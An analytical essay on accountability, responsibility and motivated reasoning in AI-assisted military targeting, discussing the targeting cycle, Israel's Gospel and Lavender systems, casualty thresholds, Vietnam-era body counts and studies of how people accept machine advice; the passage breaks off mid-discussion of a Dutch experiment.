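# Accountability and motivated reasoning in the justification of AI-assisted military decisions

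## AI in targeting, and what accountability and motivated reasoning mean

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, how and for what purpose. Computers have helped with it for decades. More recently, armed forces have added machine-learning software that sifts surveillance material, flags possible targets and suggests ways to strike them, while a person formally makes the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) traces this trend through the US programme Project Maven, the war in Ukraine and Israel's war in Gaza. A newer case is Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Media reports cited in *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describe the Maven Smart System as a key enabler of that campaign's sustained pace. The US military uses this Palantir platform to combine intelligence and manage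 targeting.

When someone later asks why an AI-assisted strike went ahead, the people responsible must give reasons, and some of those reasons come from the software's output. That output can be good evidence, or people can use it to justify a conclusion they had already reached, and the two look much alike from outside. Telling them apart starts with knowing where in the targeting process the software is used.

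### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise targeting as a cycle that runs from choosing military aims to finding, approving, striking and assessing targets. The US version in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) has six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still follows them. In practice the phases overlap and staff return to earlier ones.

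The targeting cycle begins with the commander's objectives. The commander sets priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and decides who else may validate those targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, judge that AI support for setting these objectives is still more an aspiration than a practice, though wargaming tools may influence them indirectly.

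In the second phase, target development, analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air defence network or a fuel industry, and look for the parts that matter most. They keep the intelligence, planning and legal information on each candidate target in an electronic folder. Where the risk of mischaracterising a candidate is high, the commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet it. Validation then tests the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack them. Schools, hospitals and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list. Subordinate commands then nominate targets, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list.

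Much of the current software works in this phase. It can combine satellite images, communications, biometric records and audio, detect objects of a given type in the imagery, and score people or sites. For instance, it may flag someone as a possible target because data on their daily movements and habits correlate with data on known suspects. The scores produce a ranking, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that a ranking affects which candidates the user looks at. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that the common description of it as a tool that merely assists is too benign.

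In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to targets (called weaponeering) and estimate the damage to civilians and civilian property. Software has begun to enter this phase too. A US start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, that helps choose a munition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a mechanistic or numeric process, or a casualty estimate, to be the sole basis for deciding on a strike that could harm civilians.

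In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, and subordinate commands assign forces. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the attacks. For targets that turn up at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours, they follow a faster drill: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of intelligence apply, but the file on such a target may contain less information. Software can support the tracking. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. The sixth phase is assessment of the results. Software can contribute to damage assessments and after-action reports, so the same class of tool may help select a target and help write the record of what happened to it.

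The targeting cycle produces reasons for strikes as well as targets. The planners who will carry out a strike receive the target along with the argument for attacking it, as framed by the nominating command. The doctrine is also explicit that vetting by intelligence agencies clarifies the uncertainty about a target but does not restrict the commander's authority or make the agencies share the risk of a wrong decision.

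### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can enter at almost any point. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, but the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it.

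The line between them can depend on a setting. In manual mode, the operator of the US Patriot air defence system decides whether to fire; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target by itself. Decision support does not have to involve AI. Older systems apply fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and return the same output for the same input. Systems that learn statistical patterns from large datasets can be much harder to inspect, because it is often unclear how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software strengthens human judgement, though it sometimes appears to weaken it.

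### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which "accountable" often means little more than "well behaved". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose any, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

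Under Bovens's definition, an army that publishes its principles on AI is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has questioned it and no consequences depend on its answer. Bovens also excludes propaganda, and treats consultation before a decision as separate because accountability concerns past conduct. Actors who expect hard questions may still adjust their plans beforehand.

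An armed force answers to several forums. A legislature can ask whether a bombing policy was wise, a court whether a strike was lawful, and an inspector general whether staff followed procedure. Each forum applies its own standards and may reach a different verdict, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Human rights groups and journalists can also question and judge, but they often cannot compel an answer. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, noted that the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement four and a half months after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people. The public therefore had no official account of the strike, though officers may have had to answer to superiors in private.

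The reverse difficulty is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope:

- Hold the organisation itself to account for the collective result, which avoids having to identify individuals.
- Start at the top and let the senior official answer for everyone below.
- Treat any member as answerable for the whole, which is simple but rarely just.
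- Judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method and demands the most information.

AI-assisted targeting makes that last method harder because the contributors now include people who chose training data or wrote software long before the strike, often while working outside the armed forces.

### Four kinds of responsibility and the gap between them

Accountability concerns who must answer, while responsibility concerns what they can properly answer for. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, wrote that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The word "responsibility" covers several things that people often confuse when arguing about AI.

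Suppose that a system labels a warehouse as a weapons store and an analyst agrees. An approver, whose sign-off is required before anyone acts on an AI-assisted recommendation, signs. The strike kills people, and the building turns out to have held food. Causal responsibility belongs to everything that contributed to the result, including the software. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The approver had a duty to examine the file, and signing without reading it would have been a failure in that duty even if the label had been correct. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, and it ordinarily requires that a person could have known what was at stake and could have acted otherwise. A programmer may therefore have helped cause the deaths without deserving blame for them. Legal responsibility depends on the applicable rules, which may make a state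 liable even if no individual has committed a crime.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where a machine contributes to harm but no person seems fairly responsible for it. We normally hold makers or operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. When a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, Matthias reasoned, nobody may have enough control to deserve the blame. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons by considering who could be held responsible for what they do. He argued that the programmer cannot foresee what such a weapon will do and may have warned of this, that the commanding officer does not determine its choice of target, and that punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone to be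 responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow's claim that there might be no one to blame is that people chose to build, buy and use the system. If they knew that it would sometimes err in ways nobody could foresee, they accepted that risk and can answer for doing so. This places responsibility in an earlier human decision rather than in the machine's particular output. The reply works well against the claim that nobody is responsible for anything, but less well for individual deaths, because someone who took a reasonable risk with reasonable care may not deserve blame for the result. It also leads back to the problem of many hands, in which several people may each bear some responsibility and their shares are hard to sort out. That problem concerns evidence and fairness in dividing blame, which is different from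 having no one to blame.

The gap argument is harder to make for decision support, since a person decides each case. Its strength depends on how much that person really decides. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a passive approver. Someone who had neither the time nor the information to disagree is still the official decision-maker and may be legally liable, but has little of the knowledge and control that moral blame requires.

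### Wanting an answer and wanting the right one

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. The modern account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which counts any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, which lead people to use the methods they think most appropriate for finding the correct answer, from directional goals, which lead them to use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce the answer they want.

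On Kunda's account of directional reasoning, people search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion they want, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they succeed, they accept the conclusion and feel objective, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. If they fail, they often accept the unwelcome answer. This differs from lying because people believe the conclusion they reach, and from simple wishful thinking because the need for a plausible case limits what they can conclude. A machine could matter most by helping to meet that need, since people can use a high score from an official system to justify a decision, whatever the quality of the score.

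*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a recent review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), treats wanting to be right and wanting a particular outcome as conceptually separate goals, so a person can hold both strongly. Researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the second, directional goal prevails. An analyst who sincerely wants the truth can still engage in it.

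The mistaken strike on the warehouse could have three explanations, and the signed form and ruined building would be the same in each case. If the only available images were out of date, nothing indicated this, and the analyst weighed them properly, the mistake was an honest error. If a fresh image showed food deliveries and the analyst dismissed it because the system is usually right, the mistake came from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst with that habit would have accepted a label that read "food" just as readily. If the analyst dismissed the image because headquarters wanted more targets in the district, the reasoning was motivated, and the same analyst would have welcomed an equally good image that showed crates of rifles.

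A motivated judgement differs from an unmotivated one in how the analyst would have behaved had the facts been different. Experiments on machine advice can vary the machine's answer and the preferred answer independently, but an investigator after a strike has only one case and one outcome. Even a visible double standard may mislead. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives, because people reach convenient conclusions that fit what they already believe. An analyst who has read a month of reports about arms smuggling in the district has grounds to doubt a picture of food lorries, whatever they hope to find. To show a motive, one has to vary what the person stands to gain while holding their prior beliefs steady. Hutmacher and colleagues still list telling motivated bias from other kinds among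 the field's open questions.

Motivated reasoning is also hard to separate from automation bias. Kunda's definition is broad enough to include a wish to save effort, which Hutmacher and colleagues give as a possible trigger. A tired approver who accepts a recommendation to clear the queue may be trusting the machine too much, or may want the answer that ends the task.

### How an institution can reason with a motive

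Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning is about individual minds, and an organisation such as an air force does not have a mind. Bovens's accountability framework can treat an organisation as an actor, because holding it to account for its conduct does not require attributing wishes to it. Claiming that an institution *reasoned* towards a wanted answer requires more, and such a claim can be about the institution's members, procedures or public statements.

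To claim that individual members engaged in motivated reasoning is to claim that they had a stake in an answer and weighed evidence accordingly. Promotion criteria, strike quotas or pressure from a superior can establish that they had a stake, but not that it influenced their judgement. To establish that influence, an investigator would need to see how the same people treated comparable evidence when it pointed the other way, along with messages or notes from the time. Their testimony has limited value because people who reason this way typically believe they were objective.

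Procedures can tilt results even when everyone who follows them wants only to be accurate. A rule that demands a written explanation for rejecting a recommended target but none for accepting it will favour acceptance over many cases. The overall effect of real rules is harder to judge. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and caution commanders that removing a single target may make a whole list ineffective. Taken alone, both provisions favour keeping targets. But the stated reason for making vetting optional is that vetting everything would strain the agencies and take resources from the riskiest files. The doctrine also includes a validation step and a no-strike list, which favour removing targets. Counting the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections a rule produces could show whether it tilts results. Evidence of a motive would have to come from the rule's history, especially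 from what officials knew about those errors when they adopted or kept it.

Public statements are the easiest level to observe but the weakest guide to what anyone thought. A spokesperson selects reasons for an audience after the event, and may not have taken part in the decision or believe the explanation. It helps to compare public statements with dated records. If the stated reason was in the target folder before the strike, the approver at least had access to it. If it first appears after journalists have published photographs of the dead, it may be an honest discovery or an invention, and an investigator can't tell which from the statement alone. The investigator would also need the earlier drafts, the intelligence available on the day and some sign of whether officials examined the evidence against their account as closely as the evidence for it.

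## How settings and numbers turn a policy choice into a machine output

Commanders make some of the decisions behind a strike before the software produces any output. They decide what counts as a target, how high a score must be, how many targets the staff should deliver and how many civilian deaths they will tolerate for each target. The software applies these choices thousands of times and returns names, scores or coloured lights. An investigator who opens the target folder will find an output about one person or one house, but may find no record of the policy that shaped it.

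### Choices that come before the output

Systems that learn from examples need people to label them, so the training data contains a definition of a target. If the people preparing the data label police officers as fighters because both work for the same government, the system will give high scores to people who live like police officers. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates three stages that a single score can blur together. Legal qualification determines which kinds of people an army may attack. Classification determines whether a given person is of that kind. Identification and location establish whether the person in this house, or holding this phone, is the one on file. If this last stage fails, the army can bomb a man's brother, who now has his phone, even when the system has correctly classified the man as a fighter.

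The threshold is the score above which users treat an output as a positive identification. Lowering it flags more fighters and also more people who are not fighters. Statistics can describe this tradeoff, but choosing the threshold also requires judging how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to miss a fighter.

A demand for a certain number of targets can move the threshold without anyone ordering a change. If headquarters wants 100 names a day, staff can supply the 100 highest-scoring names still on the list. Unless new intelligence keeps adding high-scoring names, each day's 100 will score lower than the previous day's.

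The limit on tolerated civilian harm filters proposals near the end of the process. Suppose the software estimates that 10 civilians are in a house. If the limit is 5, the proposal stops or goes to someone more senior. If the limit is 15, it goes ahead on a junior commander's authority, even though the house, its residents and the estimate are the same.

### One system at two thresholds

An invented example shows how much a threshold can change whom a system flags. The system scores all 1,000,000 adults in a territory, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Moving from a strict threshold to a looser one raises the share of fighters flagged from 60% to 80%, and the share of everyone else flagged from 0.2% to 1%.

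| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Others flagged | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| Total on the list | 19,940 | 33,700 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 9.7% | 28.8% |

The share of wrong names triples because the 970,000 other adults outnumber the fighters by about 32 to one, so even 1% of them is 9,700 people. The share for the whole list also understates the effect of the change. Loosening the threshold added 6,000 fighters and 7,760 other people, so a person added by the change was more likely than not to be there by mistake.

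Both columns use the same software, and only the policy has changed. Yet staff can describe either list as the people the system identified. An approver who opens one file sees a flagged person and perhaps a score, with no sign that the same person would not have been flagged a week earlier.

Old test results can also hide the change. Suppose staff check a random sample at the strict threshold, find that about 90% of the names are right, and record the system as 90% accurate. If someone then loosens the threshold, only 71% of the names on the list are right, but the briefing slides still show 90% until somebody repeats the test. A new definition of a fighter can even make the figures look better. If 4,000 of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the looser threshold are police and rescue workers, and headquarters rules that such people count as fighters, the official error rate falls from 28.8%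 to 16.9% with the same names on the list.

The looser threshold may still be defensible. It finds 6,000 more fighters, and a commander who expects them to attack a town next week has a reason to want them found. But whoever moved the threshold should explain the 7,760 additional mistakes. Calling the list the system's finding leads people to look for that explanation in the software, or to ask the person who gave final approval.

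### Gospel and Lavender

The fullest public account of such settings in a real war concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israel wanted more targets before it had software to recommend them. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks in earlier conflicts, and that in 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate to build up a stock in advance. The Gospel, or Habsora, is software that recommends buildings and other sites. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day.

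By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military credited the AI system, called the Gospel, with helping it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. That total covers every target struck, so it does not show how many the Gospel identified.

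+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with AI targeting. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas's or Palestinian Islamic Jihad's military wings. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved general use of the list, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind each name.

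The officers' testimony covers all four of the choices described above. Before the war, the army applied the category "human target" only to senior operatives, whom it was allowed to kill at home even with civilians nearby. After 7 October it extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers, and that this made the system more likely to flag civilians with similar communication patterns.

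A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more. B. also said that the total changed constantly depending on where the army set the bar, and that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence staff. By this account, 37,000 was the peak produced by one combination of settings, though many later accounts quote it as a fact about Lavender.

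Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five and then rose again. He said the limit of five made attacks difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it. Sources said the army had on several occasions authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. One source recalled deciding on their own initiative to add about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had dropped.

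A random sample of 300 would put the true rate within about three or four percentage points of the 90% figure, so the sample was probably large enough for the list it came from. But it could not establish the accuracy of lists made later with a lower threshold or a wider definition. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing, and several of the errors officers described involved people on the boundary between the two. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. These were failures of identification in Wolf's terms, and judging the phone's original owner accurately would not have prevented them.

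### What the military denied

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that no such kill list exists, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its reply to the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. In a June 2024 statement, the military called it completely false that its tools autonomously select targets or that it uses them for strikes that breach international law.

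Parts of the two accounts can both be true. The officers described people who approved the machine's suggestions with little scrutiny, not a machine that launched strikes by itself. A written rule requiring independent verification does not establish how often anyone followed it. Calling the system a "database" also resolves little, since a database can hold scores. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the commander of the military's own data science and AI centre said of an earlier system for identifying people, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." This is good evidence that officers knew the threshold was their choice, but it does not show where they set it in Gaza.

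Critics have argued that AI lets a state blame software for its decisions. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, holds that opaque outputs pass for objective evidence even when they rest on contested data, and that governments can then present mass casualties as the unintended result of algorithmic error. The Israeli military's public statements fit the first claim better than the second. In November 2023 it advertised the Gospel's contribution to thousands of strikes. When journalists asked about Lavender, it stressed the human analyst's role, played down the software's, and did not say the software had made a mistake.

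### Review time and accepted confidence

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, which complicates the picture of an officer glancing at each name for a few seconds. At the start of the war, though, the army cut the pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without checking the prediction.

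Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how US cadets use machine advice, that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. Citing the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The Post's findings are evidence against seconds-long review being the universal practice, and the 20-second figure in +972 Magazine came from B.'s account of a personal routine. But checking that a target is male takes very little time, and the Post reported that this was sometimes the only check. The evidence fits a process that varied by unit and by week better than one that was uniformly hasty or uniformly careful.

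Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case about the confidence levels. Every detailed account describes commanders or staff choosing how much confirmation to require and how much error to accept. If a commander decides that one corroborating source is enough, a careful analyst who spends an hour on the file will still approve people as targets whom the older rule would have spared.

According to the Washington Post, daily intelligence reports did not tell senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. A commander reading such a report would not have known to ask which threshold had applied, because the report did not indicate that there was one. This weakens the idea that the prestige of AI persuaded senior commanders, at least in these reports. A number produced by a machine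 can weaken scrutiny just as much when a report presents it as fact without identifying its source.

The same investigation describes a civilian harm estimate that worked in a similar way. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts used phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were currently in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. Someone had chosen an occupancy rate of 25% as the threshold. If the rate was at or below it, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision, so the commander received that choice as a green light. The formula missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. It also applied a district's average to single buildings, so a block in which every family had stayed could show green because the neighbours had fled.

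Later reporting supports the claim that Israel raised the number of civilians it would put at risk. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. It found that the military had authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, and had dropped its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. From November 2023, the military allowed half as many civilians to be endangered in strikes on low-level targets. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October and said its methods remained lawful.

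In April 2024, before that acknowledgement, a military spokesman said that no Hamas member "was automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties" (The Washington Times, 2024). He also denied that the military had ever targeted an individual with 100 civilian casualties expected. The New York Times later found that the high command had approved a few strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. The first denial is compatible with this reporting, because authority to approve a strike is different from automatic approval. The second is harder to reconcile with it, unless the spokesman was distinguishing civilians at risk from expected casualties.

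Casualty records show how many people a strike killed, but not how many deaths the staff had predicted or whether a machine had suggested the target. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the New York Times used the monitoring group's data, which included 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. More than two years on, the public evidence about the Gospel and Lavender still came largely from journalists. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay on AI and destruction in Gaza introduces them as systems discussed in media reports.

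B.'s account of the threshold comes close to describing officers who changed the standard of evidence to get the answer they wanted, but it does not by itself establish motivated reasoning. Officers who knowingly accept more mistakes to get more targets are making a trade-off, however harsh, and may understand it clearly. Their reasoning would be motivated if wanting targets had led them to overrate the list, for instance by trusting the 90% figure after the threshold had moved. One source recalled a protocol under which officers who doubted a name could still tell themselves that "statistically it's fine". That could reflect motivated reasoning, automation bias or a misunderstanding of what a sample can show, and the testimony does not show which.

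### Body counts and truck counts

Armies were justifying force with numbers long before machine learning. In Vietnam, US commanders pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Without a front line to show who was winning, the body count became a measure of progress and of an officer's performance. The count depended on who was classed as an enemy, and veterans recalled an informal rule that any dead Vietnamese was Viet Cong. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had held commands in the war, 61% said the counts were often inflated.

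The US military also scored villages with its Hamlet Evaluation System, which turned reports about enemy presence and government control into ratings of how far the government had secured each one. The ratings depended on the subjective judgements of the people who filled in the forms, some of whom manipulated the data, but the totals looked like measurements by the time they reached headquarters. Critics later named the habit of relying only on what can be counted the "McNamara fallacy", after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara.

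Igloo White brought sensors and computers into this practice. From late 1967, US aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used computers to estimate where convoys were heading and directed bombers to them. In 1971, US Senate staff found that the Air Force had claimed to destroy far more trucks in the previous year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. The sensors detected noise and vibration but could not confirm that a truck had been destroyed, so the Air Force relied on its own rules about what counted as a kill.

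The comparison with Lavender is limited because the Vietnam body counts and truck counts measured the results of attacks, while a threshold helps decide whom to attack. An inflated body count could encourage further killing, but a lowered threshold puts particular people on a list. The Vietnam figures could also be checked roughly against the number of trucks or soldiers the enemy could possibly have, whereas an army that scores a whole population may have no independent count of fighters to compare with its list. In both cases, though, superiors wanted a high number and their subordinates controlled the definition behind it.

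### Whether a number can stand in for proportionality

The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. This proportionality rule compares two things that have no common unit. US forces nevertheless adopted a numerical aid called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level enemy commander. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

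*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that decision-support systems extend a long trend in which armed forces translate legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. The worry is that the number will replace the judgement it was supposed to inform. For example, a limit of 15 civilian deaths for every low-ranking fighter would allow an attack that puts 14 civilians at risk, whether the target is a sentry or someone preparing to fire a rocket. Unless someone separately asks what killing each fighter would achieve, nobody has weighed the civilian harm against the military gain. An Israeli officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. made this complaint about the fixed limits, saying that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

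A fixed number may also act as what psychologists call an anchor, a first figure from which people adjust too little. An officer who starts from 15 may regard eight expected deaths as restraint, but might have found eight shocking without that starting figure. The estimate itself covers only what its designers chose to count. A strike that kills nobody outside the target house but cuts off a district's water can pass with a low score, because estimates of immediate deaths leave out later harm.

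Defenders of the Israeli rules reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of a casualty threshold. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a response to the New York Times, points out that an attack within the threshold may be disproportionate and one above it may be proportionate. The number determines who may authorise a strike, and that person must still apply the law. The response adds that the newspaper left out many proposals that authorised commanders had cancelled or suspended. This account of the rule is right, but its strength as a defence depends on whether officers approving strikes below the limit did weigh each case, and A.'s testimony and the military's statements contradict each other on that point.

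### Auditing a setting

One advantage of explicit numbers over intuition is that other people can inspect them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that a model that reports its degree of certainty could ideally make targeting more transparent and accurate, provided that analysts and commanders understand how it reached both the target and the certainty, and that other intelligence corroborates the result. B. defended the machine more bluntly, preferring a statistical mechanism to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, because grief and anger can distort an officer's view of every file in ways nobody can reconstruct, while a threshold applies equally to everyone with the same score. But B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, which is a reason to worry that people may approve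 more strikes when the decision feels less like theirs.

In the invented example, an auditor with the stored scores and a log of changes could rerun the list at the strict threshold and see which 13,760 people the looser one had added. By investigating a random few hundred of them, the auditor could learn that more than half were not fighters. The log would show who changed the threshold and when, and whether anyone had tested the list since. If a team of analysts had instead gradually loosened their standard just as far because headquarters wanted more names, the auditor would have no way to rerun their decisions at the old standard.

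The advantage exists only if the armed force keeps each version of the training data, records every change of threshold and the reason for it, and labels AI-derived findings so that later readers can recognise them. The Washington Post account suggests that reports to Israeli commanders lacked such labels. An auditor also needs an independent way to establish who the dead were. If the auditor uses the army's definition of a fighter, and that definition has come to include police and rescue workers, the audit will confirm the error rate that the army already reports.

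Proportionality is harder to audit than identification because no later discovery can show whether an expected harm was excessive. An auditor can still compare predicted deaths with actual ones and check how estimates are distributed around a limit. If a limit of 20 produces many proposals with estimates of 19 or 20 and hardly any with 21 or 22, the limit has influenced the proposals. Planners may have switched to a smaller bomb or waited until neighbours left, as a limit should encourage them to do, or they may have reworked the estimate until it fitted. Earlier drafts of each estimate would help distinguish these cases by showing whether planners changed the weapon or the time of attack, or only revised the headcount for the same bomb at the same hour.

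## How people accept or reject machine advice

An analyst or approver often has a view of the target before the software's recommendation arrives. They may have read a month of reports about the district, or know that headquarters expects to find a weapons store there. How they treat the recommendation can depend on whether it fits that view.

Suppose an analyst thinks, from earlier intelligence, that a site has a 70% chance of being military, and that a system labels 90% of military sites and 20% of civilian sites "military". Among 1,000 sites like this one, 700 would be military, and the system would label 630 of them "military", along with 60 of the 300 civilian sites. A "military" label should therefore raise the analyst's estimate to 630 out of 690, or 91%. The system would label the other 70 military sites and 240 civilian sites "civilian", so that label should lower the estimate to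 70 out of 310, or 23%. An analyst who trusts the system too much or too little will arrive at different estimates.

### Three patterns and what they predict

Automation bias would push the analyst's estimate past both figures, close to certainty in whichever answer the machine gave. Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, would leave the estimate near 70% either way. Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs and discounting advice that doesn't, so the estimate would rise after a confirming answer and barely fall after a contrary one.

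| Analyst who starts at 70% | After "military" | After "civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the advice correctly | 91% | 23% |
| Automation bias | Close to 100% | Close to 0% |
| Algorithm aversion | Slightly above 70% | Slightly below 70% |
| Selective adherence | 91% or higher | Slightly below 70% |

A researcher can rarely identify the pattern from one decision. An analyst who accepts a "military" answer could be showing automation bias or selective adherence, and one who rejects a "civilian" answer could be showing algorithm aversion or selective adherence. To tell them apart, the researcher has to see how the same person, or comparable people, treat both kinds of answer. Even then, selective adherence need not come from wanting a particular answer. Someone who does not care what the site turns out to be may still stick to a first estimate because they overrate their own reading of the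 evidence.

In earlier research, people's responses to machine advice vary. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, notes in its literature summary that people often discount advice far from their first judgement, yet clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. It also covers an experiment in which people who overrated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. *What's the Difference?* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10.

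### Teachers, scores and surnames

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reported three experiments in the Netherlands that set machine advice against other evidence. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They told everyone the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to follow.

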